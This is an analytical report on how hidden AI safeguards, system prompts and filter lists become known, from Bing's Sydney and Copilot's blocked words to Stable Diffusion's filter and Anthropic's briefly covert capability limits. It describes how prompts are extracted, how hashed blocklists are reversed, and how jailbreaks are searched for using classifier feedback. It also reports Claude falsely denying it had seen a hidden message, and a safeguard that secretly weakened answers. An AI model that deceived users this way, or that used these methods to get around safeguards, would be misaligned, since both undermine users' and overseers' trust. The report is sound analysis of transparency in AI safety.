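Another check is whether the model's behaviour matches the text. Willison tried this on Fable 5.1, using an example from the published prompt in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. The model declined to draw Sonic in almost exactly the words of the example and offered the same replacement, a skateboarding axolotl. An invented rule would be very unlikely to match such peculiar behaviour. The same test would work on an unpublished passage if it describes something equally odd. If Claude refuses to write malware, however, that does not confirm a rule against it, because training alone could explain the refusal.

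A model's denials are no more reliable than its disclosures. Shortly after the Fable 5.2 leak, Pliny put a sentence about liking turtles into a hidden tag that accompanies each message on Claude's website. Claude replied twice that the message was blank, but when Pliny asked it to guess an animal he liked, it guessed the turtle. Willison's evidence about the extra blocks of instructions also came from the model's account, although that account is more believable because the tool appears in the earlier published prompt.

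Even a perfect copy is accurate only for particular settings and a particular date. Two people with different features switched on could extract different but accurate texts from the same model. Anthropic lists three versions of the Opus 5 prompt between July and November. The first remained current for 98 days and the second for ten. The October version added guidance on children's medicine doses, and the November version added a long passage on helping people decide how to vote. Someone who compared the July leak with the November prompt might wrongly conclude that the leak was fake.

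### Faster leaks or more publicity

Going by the dates alone, leaks have become faster, from about a day in 2023 to a couple of hours in 2026, but the real change is smaller. Reporters dated Liu's extraction only to the day after the announcement, so it could have come anywhere from a few hours to nearly two days after Microsoft opened the preview. Liu also belonged to a limited group of testers, whereas anyone could start attacking Fable 5.2 at once. Two dates more than three years apart also cannot show whether the change was steady, or whether some prompts in between took much longer to leak.

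Publicity has changed. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reported that the company began testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about disturbing replies from a chatbot of that name. Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies, but the post was still online in February. The codename that Microsoft told its chatbot to hide had therefore been on the company's own website for 76 days before Microsoft announced the new Bing, but it became news only after Liu's leak.

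The forum post revealed a name and none of the rules, so it isn't strictly a slow prompt leak, but it does suggest how long a secret can appear to last when few people are looking. The early testers in India also had less to work with, because the data scientist Riley Goodside didn't draw attention to how easily a user could override a language model's instructions until September 2022. The blogger Shawn Wang used such a method to recover the prompts behind an assistant from the note-taking company Notion, and Liu's attack on Bing was of the same kind.

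By 2026 prompt extraction had regular practitioners and an audience. Pliny keeps his leaks in a public collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* drew on the rival collection that Breunig used. More than 55,000 GitHub users had starred that collection. An audience of that size gives people a reason to be ready to extract a prompt on release day, and makes a successful extraction much less likely to go unnoticed. More attempts and more publicity would both shorten the recorded time a prompt stays secret, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed than in 2023.

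Separating the two effects requires knowing how many people tried to extract the prompts and how often they failed. Developers may have those figures in their logs. Controlled experiments can measure how often extraction succeeds, but not how many people attempt it on the day a new Claude model comes out.

### What an attacker gains from the text

A September report by 凤凰网 carried a headline saying that hackers had cracked Fable 5.1. Pliny had posted the model's system prompt, but reading a system prompt does not turn off any filters. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes classifiers that screened each request to Fable 5 before the model answered, and these would still have applied to someone who knew the entire prompt.

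The system prompt also contains some safeguards itself. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version it reserves for approved organisations, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt. Anyone who reads the prompt can learn which protections depend on it, and may guess that they are weaker where the same model runs without it.

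How much a leaked prompt helps an attacker depends on whether its rules need secrecy to work. Sydney's codename was worthless as a secret once anyone had read it. The Fable 5.2 text reportedly requires Claude to refuse bank transfers even when the user authorises them, and to ignore any claim that Anthropic has lifted its restrictions. Such rules can work just as well when they are public, if the model follows them. Anthropic publishes its general rules on weapons and malicious code, which suggests that it does not rely on their secrecy. The exact cues that trigger a classifier would be more useful to an attacker, but the press accounts of these leaks do not include any.

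A list of leaks also cannot show what share of all prompts leak. Bing and Claude attracted unusually many curious people, whereas the prompt for a dentist's booking assistant might stay secret for years because nobody thinks to ask for it.

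## Protections found in software on users' devices

Some safeguards run on the user's phone or computer, so the developer has to ship a copy of them. Whoever finds the file can read or run it, and anyone else with the same software can check the finding. System prompts are harder to verify because people usually get them from the model's own answers, and a model can invent text. The developer cannot see people examining a safeguard file or limit how many guesses they test on their own machines.

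### Copilot's blocked words

GitHub opened a limited preview of its programming assistant Copilot at the end of June 2021. By August, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, was decoding a list of blocked words he had found in the software. NYU's *Banned* puts the list at 1,170 words. It included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. Copilot would not respond to the listed words or suggest them.

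GitHub had stored the words as hashes so that no customer would stumble on a file full of slurs. A hash function turns a word into a number that is hard to turn back into the word. Copilot could hash each word it processed and check whether the number was on its list. But anybody can hash a guess and make the same check. Hashing protects a long random password quite well but does little to hide swear words, because most of them are easy to guess.

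Dolan-Gavitt (2021) published his code, *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, as an add-on for an existing password-cracking program. The code shows that GitHub's hash had only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for accidental matches. If the hash spreads words evenly, a random string has about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of matching something on the list. Someone who tries 500,000 dictionary words should expect almost no accidental matches and can trust the results. Trying every string of eight letters, however, would produce about 49 matches for each entry, nearly all of them gibberish. Copilot's behaviour could not show which match was the real word, because software that compares only hashes would block the gibberish too.

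Many programmers still ran into the block without an explanation. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, an undated discussion on GitHub, one user had heard about the banned words but reported the problem as a bug anyway, because GitHub had not documented it. Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary database categories. For these users the blocks were false positives, and a published list would at least have explained why Copilot had stopped working.

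### Apple's NeuralHash

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The next day, Gurman (2021) reported Apple's defence of the plan in *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn’t create a backdoor*. The matching tool, NeuralHash, is an AI safeguard only in a loose sense, because it would have screened uploads to a photo service, not the use of an AI model. But it is a neural network that screens content, and Apple had not published its details.

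NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should give similar pictures the same or nearly the same value, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. It shrinks a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network reduces that to 128 numbers. A fixed table of multipliers turns these into 96 sums, and the sign of each sum becomes a 1 or a 0. Apple planned to compare the resulting 96 bits with those of known abuse images, and to have staff review an account after about thirty matches.

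A pseudonymous programmer called AsuharietYgvar published a working copy of Apple's NeuralHash model on 18 August 2021, thirteen days after Apple's announcement, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021). The model had been on iPhones for about eight months, since the release of iOS 14.3 in December 2020, but few outsiders had any reason to look for it until August.

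AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* explains why AsuharietYgvar thought the model was genuine. The file names began the same way as names in Apple's documentation, and the parts that anyone could check behaved as Apple had described. The notes to AsuharietYgvar's *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX* (2021) also report that the rebuilt copy matched a Mac more closely than an iPad did. The rebuilt model's hash differed from the Mac's in 2 of the 96 bits, while the iPad's differed in 9 because of small rounding differences between devices.

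Within hours of publication another programmer produced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash. It also told reporters that a second matching system on its servers, whose details it kept secret, would catch such errors before a person saw the pictures. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Tsai quotes, doubted that the second system had been part of the original design, because Apple had not discussed it in its first specification.

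Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the discovery changed little. To frame an innocent person, an attacker would also need a hash from Apple's database, which Apple had encrypted, and would have to get past the second system and the human reviewers. The more direct danger was that someone with an abuse image could check whether altering it had changed its hash. Apple could have made that harder by concealing NeuralHash better, but this would have undercut its claim that outsiders could verify the system. Anyone worried about detection could also stop uploading photos to iCloud.

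Apple withdrew the plan but left NeuralHash on its devices, which later let outsiders test its reliability. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the model from an iPhone running a later version of the system and tested it on photographs of faces. They found several accidental collisions after about 65,000 pictures, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first after roughly 280 trillion. They only needed to run the network freely, without understanding its design. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

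### What the Stable Diffusion filter left out

The clearest benefit from inspecting a hidden safeguard came a year after NeuralHash, with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Stability AI released it on 22 August 2022, three days after the developers added a safety filter. The filter's code was public but undocumented, and the developers had hidden the list of things it was supposed to block.

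Stable Diffusion's filter relied on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of 768 numbers. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. The filter held 17 such lists, one for each forbidden concept, and blacked out any picture whose list was too close to one of them. It also held three lists for "special care" concepts, and if a picture resembled one of these, the filter became slightly stricter about the 17 forbidden ones.

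The developers had shipped the numbers without the phrases behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the phrases by guessing and comparing, much as Dolan-Gavitt had recovered Copilot's words. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly. The main computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar, not counting the researchers' time, including the time spent working out which version of CLIP the filter used. They had published by 11 October, six or seven weeks after the release.

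Guessing is easier here than with an ordinary hash, because a wrong guess with a similar meaning gives a similar list of numbers, so the searcher can tell when a guess is close. An exact match is much stronger evidence than in Copilot's case, since two different phrases are very unlikely to agree on all 768 numbers. A near match is less trustworthy. One of the two concepts the researchers could not match exactly was about nudity, and their best guess scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity. They later learned that the real phrase referred to a child, which the guess had missed.

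They learned this because someone pointed them to a plain copy of the list. It was in a public repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that also built a filter for explicit images, but no other page linked to it. Like Sydney's name on Microsoft's support forum, the list was public but in a place where hardly anyone would look. The developers had not mentioned it even when a user asked them directly what the concepts were.

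All 17 concepts concerned sex or nudity, and the three special ones were depictions of children. Rando and colleagues had already generated violent pictures that the filter let through, but these showed only that some violence got past. The list showed that the filter did not check for violence or gore at all. The extra care for children only tightened the checks for sexual content, so violent pictures of children got through as well.

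This mattered most to people building products on Stable Diffusion. A company making a drawing app for schools might reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" covered gore. If it had known that the filter didn't, it could have added a second one. Anyone who wanted to make violent pictures could discover the gap by trying, so hiding the list mainly concealed it from people who wanted to close it.

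The recovered list also helped explain false positives. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. The researchers could see from the list that the blocked pictures had all come too close to the concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), but not why CLIP made that association.

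### Apple Intelligence's readable and encrypted files

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, email and photos, first reached Mac users in a test version of macOS 15.1 at the end of July 2024. About a week later, a Reddit user reported finding what looked like its system prompts in ordinary text files. *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* (Tsai) puts the number of files at 29, several of which contained instructions in plain English. Finding them required a Mac with the test software and a search through its system folders.

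Some of Apple's instructions were meant to stop its model from inventing facts, and others to keep its output appropriate. Willison (2024) was amused that Apple had politely asked the model not to hallucinate. After reading the instructions meant to keep offensive content out of images, he predicted that people could easily get around them, but he did not report testing this.

A genuine file may not do what it appears to do. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* questioned whether these instructions directly produced the results that users saw. Researchers can tell what a Copilot hash or a Stable Diffusion threshold does by reading the surrounding code. Instructions written in English need a further test, such as changing the text and seeing whether the output changes.

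Apple encrypted another set of safety files. A programmer called BlueFalconHD published them in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, with an account of how to obtain the key. Encryption is a weak defence here because the computer has to decrypt the rules to apply them, so the key must be available on a machine that belongs to the person Apple is hiding the rules from. This makes it hard to follow Kerckhoffs's advice to keep only the key secret.

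### How long the files stayed unread

| Hidden material | First shipped | Found and made public | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's word list | End of June 2021 (limited preview) | August 2021 | Up to 2 months |
| NeuralHash | December 2020 | 18 August 2021 | 8 months |
| Stable Diffusion's concepts | 22 August 2022 | By 11 October 2022 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Apple Intelligence's readable instructions | End of July 2024 (test version) | By 6 August 2024 | 1 week |

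These times are a poor measure of how hard the secrets were to recover. The Stable Diffusion list stayed secret for weeks, although the decisive computation took a minute. NeuralHash stayed secret longest, mainly because people didn't know it was there, and it was recovered less than two weeks after Apple's announcement. Its time can't be measured from launch, because Apple never launched the service it was built for.

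Four cases are also a small sample, and they leave out any list that nobody has decoded.

### Reasons for hiding a list

In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, Veale (2024) says that owners of word lists keep them secret because people can easily avoid a blocked word once they know it, as spammers do when they use odd spellings to get past filters. He adds that secrecy also lets the owners use crude filters, which often block a particular sentence without a good explanation. Dolan-Gavitt thought embarrassment partly explained the secrecy of Copilot's list, since some entries seemed to him to protect GitHub's reputation more than its users.

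Stable Diffusion's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had disguised the concepts for a different reason, so that fewer users would come across explicit language. The researchers considered this a fair concern but thought secrecy did more harm. A warning above a published list would have addressed most of the concern.

The argument about evasion is also weaker for software that the user controls. Someone running Stable Diffusion at home can delete the filter without knowing which words it contains. The argument is better for NeuralHash, which Apple would have used to check its own customers, but Apple's stronger protections were the encrypted database and the second matching system, and neither depended on hiding the model on the phone.

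### Settings and servers

Researchers can have a copy of a safeguard and still not know how the developer uses it. For example, they can use NeuralHash to calculate the hash of any picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, but that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose.

The accidental release of Claude Code's source code has a similar limit. Anthropic included the code in an update on 31 March 2026, and Trend Micro put its length at 512,000 lines. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that a developer's error was to blame, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. There is no good evidence that the code exposed an undisclosed safeguard against misuse. Two bloggers, alex000kim (2026) and jamesheal, describe a hidden measure that would mislead competitors trying to copy Claude, but this would protect Anthropic's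 business. The measure is off by default in the lines that jamesheal prints, and it is unclear whether Anthropic switched it on.

This kind of inspection can't reach filters that stay on a company's servers. In 2022, OpenAI described the safety filter in its image generator, DALL·E, only in general terms. Rando and colleagues complained that outsiders didn't know exactly which concepts it blocked. Unlike with Stable Diffusion, they had no stored numbers to compare their guesses with.

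Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of a server's word list by trying words one at a time. Veale describes how the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through a Coca-Cola advertising app in 2016 and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". That worked because the app checked single words and showed whether it accepted each one. Testers have no comparable list of inputs to try on a classifier that assesses whole conversations.

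## Hidden filters and silent changes noticed in use

People sometimes discover a filter on a company's server by accident, because it makes a product behave strangely. OpenAI's users found three hidden measures this way between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's silent limits on Claude Fable 5 caused an uproar in June 2026, but critics learned of them from Anthropic's system card. Probably no one would have noticed them otherwise.

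### Three discoveries by OpenAI's users

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL·E 2 was using a new technique to make the people in its pictures more diverse. The technique applied whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. OpenAI did not say that it worked by adding words to users' prompts, but users inferred this within days. When they requested a picture of a person holding a sign and left the wording open, some of the signs read "black" or "female".

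At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it could not write the name David Mayer and would stop mid-reply with an error message. They soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false and damaging claims about both men, and Hood had threatened to sue, so users inferred that OpenAI had put a simple name filter on top of the model. In early December OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, but it did not publish the list of blocked names. Reporters at Ars Technica had run into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, more than a year before the filter became widely known.

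OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Late that month, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that its tone changed when they wrote about their feelings. Some found the name of a model they had not selected in the technical data sent with the replies. Many concluded that OpenAI was quietly taking away a product they paid for. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router that switched models for individual messages. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

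In each case users had specific evidence. A reply that stops at the same name every time is hard to explain as an ordinary error, and anyone can test it. A change of tone is weaker evidence because a chatbot's tone varies anyway. The model name in the data therefore made the rerouting much easier to establish.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Fable 5

In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic left a fourth area, help with developing frontier language models, out of the post and described it only in Section 1.5 of the system card.

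Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original. The restricted subjects included the systems that companies use to train large models and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer requests on these subjects itself instead of passing them to another model, and Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. It could change the prompt before the model received it, add a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or adjust a small number of the model's weights. The affected requests, about 0.03% of traffic, would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

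Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, and because its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Neither reason explains why the limits were hidden, since a visible block would serve both purposes.

### Critics read the card

Researchers learned of the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 by reading its model card, though headlines about "secret sabotage" could suggest that they had caught the model holding back. The blogger Jonathon Ready was surprised to find such a policy in a model card, and Willison credited him with drawing attention to it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the same passage on release day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude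 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release and centred on that passage. None of these accounts includes an answer that was shown to be deliberately weak.

Sources disagree on what a weakened answer would have looked like. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. The original card ruled this out, so anyone checking for a switch of models would have been looking for the wrong thing.

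Some users did become suspicious. One team of programmers wondered whether the safeguard was involved after Fable 5 claimed to have tested work that then failed. Their task involved databases and servers, not language models, so it was outside the scope Anthropic had described. They could not tell whether the safeguard applied more widely than stated or the model had made a mistake.

Most users would never have encountered the safeguard. If it affected 0.03% of requests at random, someone would have had to send about 2,300 requests to have a 50% chance of encountering it once, and would then have had to recognise it. People who build language models would have encountered it far more often, but to recognise it they would still have needed to know how good the answer should have been.

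Users might have noticed a badly made version. In a passage on the model's welfare, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic tracked signs of distress during development and found no increase in the version it launched. This suggests that users had less to notice than they would have had with the prototypes, though the launched version could still have left other traces.

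### Two days of silence

Anthropic reversed its decision on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. It told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API would get a refusal with a reason. The limits stayed in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic also defended them on national security grounds, because it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips.

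Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June, and the card's list of changes describes the new behaviour as already in place. Anthropic had told users that the rollout would start that week, so the silent version probably ran for about two days, perhaps slightly longer in some products. The export-control suspension on 12 June ended any chance of comparing the two versions in normal use that week. Nobody is known to have caught the silent version weakening a particular answer before Anthropic replaced it.

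The rewritten card no longer includes the description that caused the backlash. Its list of changes notes that an earlier version existed, and its welfare section mentions that the first safeguards altered the model's capabilities while it ran. Anyone who wants the original wording has to rely on copies people made that week.

### Anthropic's case for silence

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company made the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, and that building one takes time. With an invisible safeguard, the company could aim more narrowly, with "very few false positives", and release the model sooner.

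Hiding a filter lets the developer target only the requests it wants to stop. If attackers can see when a filter acts, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer also has to block a wide range of similar requests, including many harmless ones.

Later events give this argument some support. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that Fable 5 had already handed over to Opus 4.8 while they were trying to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which seems far from building a frontier model. But Anthropic published no error rates for either version, and one case is not enough to tell how much worse the visible filter was. People outside the company also had no way to check how few false positives the silent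 version had produced.

The argument about speed looks weaker. On release day Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, and the next day the company announced that it would do so. The classifier may have been cruder than Anthropic wanted, but the company evidently had an alternative to a silent safeguard that did not require a long delay.

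The other benefit of hidden safeguards is that they deny attackers feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The method found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers by improving its prompts step by step, based on whether the classifier had flagged each one. This kind of search gets little guidance if the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

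Suppose that an unrestricted Fable 5 finds an excellent solution to a hard research problem once in ten attempts, and that the silent safeguard reduces this to zero. If the safeguard displayed a notice, an attacker would know after one attempt that a jailbreak had failed. Without a notice, one poor answer is weak evidence, because nine out of ten would be poor anyway. The attacker needs 29 poor answers in a row before the chance that an unrestricted model would produce them falls below 5%. If excellent solutions turn up only once in fifty attempts, the attacker needs 149. The attacker has to repeat this test for every new jailbreak, and each extra request gives Anthropic another chance to detect the attack.

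The Fable 5 case did not test how quickly people uncover a hidden safeguard. The silent version lasted only two days, and no account from that time describes an organised attempt to get around it. Anthropic had also published what the safeguard was for and how it worked, so a competitor who received weak answers about training systems could make a good guess at the cause.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks but does not answer why, if silence works so well against jailbreaks, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology, where the danger is more immediate. One possible reason is that a silently weakened answer can itself be dangerous. A security engineer who asks for the flaws in a hospital's software and gets a deliberately incomplete list may leave the rest unrepaired, whereas one who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

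### What silence costs ordinary users

Users can complain about a false positive only if they know it happened. The filters on Fable 5 were visible, and complaints arrived quickly. Lambert wrote on release day that examples of users triggering the cybersecurity and biology filters were already spreading online, and that the filters looked quite sensitive. The software engineer Osmani later published a list of harmless requests that had gone to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Another user triggered a filter by asking how intelligence affects results on a well-known psychological test about water levels.

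Reports like these give a company examples of mistakes to correct, and Anthropic retrained its biology classifier that summer. Nobody could have sent it similar examples for the silent safeguard. The company could still have looked for mistakes in its own records, but it would have had to guess which users had a legitimate purpose. A silent filter could also widen over time without outsiders being able to tell.

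The safeguard can damage trust well beyond the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected it to affect. That figure is an average over all users. The safeguard would weaken about 3% of the affected organisations' requests if they sent 1% of all traffic, and about 30% if they sent only 0.1%. The table shows how likely a weak answer is to be deliberate at each of these rates, assuming that 5% of answers would be weak even without the safeguard and that the safeguard always produces a weak one.

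| Share of requests the safeguard affects | Chance that a weak answer is deliberate |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (average user) | 0.6% |
| 3% | 38% |
| 30% | 90% |

Ordinary programmers could reasonably ignore the safeguard, but people who train language models could not, and many people did not know which group they were in. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with friends in AI safety research, much of which involves training models. Almost none of them could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Lambert also wrote that he could not trust the model for his own work. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but added that it had not fully repaired the broken trust. These critics' reactions do not show how many customers left, but they do show that people changed their plans without having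 received any answer they knew to be weakened.

Silent safeguards also make a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first by passing its refusals on to Opus 4.8 and then by counting them as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but scores dropped sharply on science questions that the filters often blocked. Vals AI could separate the model's ability from the effect of its filters because the refusals were visible. A silent safeguard would have produced a lower score, and testers might have concluded that the model was bad at the subject.

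The silent safeguard also conflicted with Anthropic's own principles. Claude's constitution, a public document on how Anthropic wants the model to behave (not the classifier rules of the same name), asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not doing so. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the safeguard steered Claude in the opposite direction. Anthropic had trained the model to be open about withholding help, then added a system that withheld it secretly. Anyone relying on the constitution to predict how Fable 5 would handle these requests would have been wrong.

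### Whether a capable adversary could tell

Critics also argued that the silent safeguard would mislead honest users and barely slow down its intended targets. In the discussion below *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader predicted that a Chinese state team would need a few hours to learn to recognize the weakened answers, and could then treat them like refusals. An individual researcher would have neither the time nor the expertise to do this.

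Another reader doubted that the weakening would be so easy to notice, because someone who has never seen Fable 5's best work on AI research has nothing to compare the weakened version with. This objection applies less to a large AI laboratory, which can compare Fable 5's answers with its own solutions to problems it has solved in private. If Fable 5 kept falling short on those problems but did well on similar ones in other fields, the laboratory would have strong grounds for suspicion. A smaller competitor might have no such problems to use.

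An attacker who sends the same question dozens of times may attract Anthropic's attention. But when a model gives its best answer only occasionally, honest users also repeat their questions and keep the best result, which makes the attacker harder to identify.

Both sides were arguing from plausible guesses. No one has published a test in which a skilled team tried to tell the silent version of Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. Anthropic could have run such a test fairly easily before the release. If a skilled team could tell the two apart in an afternoon, the safeguard burdened honest users while providing very little protection.

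### Safeguards that nobody notices

The hidden safeguards in DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT left visible evidence. DALL·E 2 put the hidden words on the signs it drew, and ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a sentence. A safeguard that makes answers slightly worse on a narrow subject leaves no such evidence, and the better it works, the less likely it is to be discovered and recorded.

Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about Fable 5's limits, at least for a while. Readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* wondered why it had not. One suggested the company wanted to encourage other labs to adopt similar limits. Another thought the main threat to secrecy came from Anthropic's own researchers, who would have objected to it, and that a whistleblower would have done much more harm to the company's reputation than an admission.

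User complaints are an unreliable way to detect hidden safeguards. People often suspect AI companies of weakening their models to save money, and occasionally they are right. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026 developers complained that Anthropic had made Claude Code worse through unannounced changes. Among so many suspicions, a correct one about a hidden safeguard would not stand out. Users can also miss a switch to a weaker model. The user who had been checking the mathematics in the machine-learning paper said that Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they learned of the switch only from the notice.

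Systematic testing would do better, but only if the testers knew where to look. Suppose a hidden safeguard lowers the success rate on one subject from 80% to 70%. Testers who know the subject need about 290 restricted requests, and as many unrestricted ones for comparison, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testers who do not know the subject have to sample ordinary use. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, they would need nearly a million requests to collect 290 restricted ones, and they would still not know which ones those were. Forethought warns that a company could also apply a hidden change to one political party or a single person, and other people could then send any number of requests without encountering it.

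## Experiments on recovering prompts and copying filters

Records of leaks, such as Pliny's copies of Claude's prompts, rarely include the full, correct text of the prompt or a count of failed attempts. Researchers can get both by hiding a text they chose themselves, and they can also fix the number of attempts beforehand. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because a prompt from a test collection may be easier or harder to extract than a company's guarded prompt.

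### Prompts with a known text

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried to extract 853 short prompts, drawn from three public collections, from 11 language models using only black-box access. Their full attack sent 105 queries, five written by hand and 100 paraphrased by GPT-4. The attack cost less than $1 per prompt on GPT-4, where they used only the 15 best queries to save money.

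An extraction counted as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt word for word, and approximate if it contained at least 90% of the text in the right order. GPT-4 revealed 63% of the prompts exactly and 86% approximately. Across the 11 models, the average approximate rate ranged from 68% to 95%. The models had no instructions to keep the prompts secret in this part of the experiment.

The researchers also wanted to identify accurate extractions without seeing the original prompt, as an attacker would have to. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions for which they knew the true prompt. The model compared each extraction with others from the same target and estimated how much of the true prompt it contained. When the model's confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the language models they examined, and about 80% of the time for the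 weakest, Alpaca. Agreement between extractions was useful evidence because the researchers had first measured how often extractions that agreed were correct.

A version of Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt dated 4 March 2024 was already public. Nine days later, Zhang and colleagues extracted a very similar text, but it lacked three sentences about controversial views and stereotypes and had one new sentence. Several different attacks produced this same version. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime. This is plausible, but the attacks would also have agreed if the model had always left out those three sentences.

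The researchers then tried a defence that withheld any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. Extraction fell to zero on three models, including GPT-4. But when they adapted their attack to the filter, they still extracted between 68% and 80% of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, depending on the collection. They extracted almost none from Alpaca, apparently because it was too weak to follow the adapted instructions.

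### Forty-one commercial models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) used a coding agent, an AI system that can plan and send its own requests, as the attacker. The agent had ordinary black-box access through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It chose among 28 techniques, tracked which ones worked, and had up to 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models. The paper reports success on all 41, on the first attempt in 85% of cases. It does not report the cost or the hours spent.

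Success here meant a consistency score of at least 0.7. To calculate the score, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure how similar the answers were. They did this for answers the agent got by repeating a technique and by switching to another, and averaged the two results. The success rate depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold.

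| Minimum consistency score | Models counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46% |

Consistency compares the extracted answers only with each other, not with the true prompt. In the paper's worked example, two answers name the same developer and describe an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. They score 0.891, yet nearly any commercial chatbot could describe itself this way. Zheng and colleagues classed 68% of their extractions as basic identity and general guidelines like these. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and only about 2% reproduced a prompt word for word.

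Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt. Programmers who connect to a model through a service like OpenRouter usually supply their own system prompt, and the company's chatbot prompt does not normally apply. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document to quote. A model that consistently gives a false account of itself can still score well. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, and six never named the right one.

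There is better evidence that some of the extractions were real. The text extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt xAI had published. A prompt extracted from one part of Claude Code scored 0.94 for similarity to a copy that other people had taken from the software itself.

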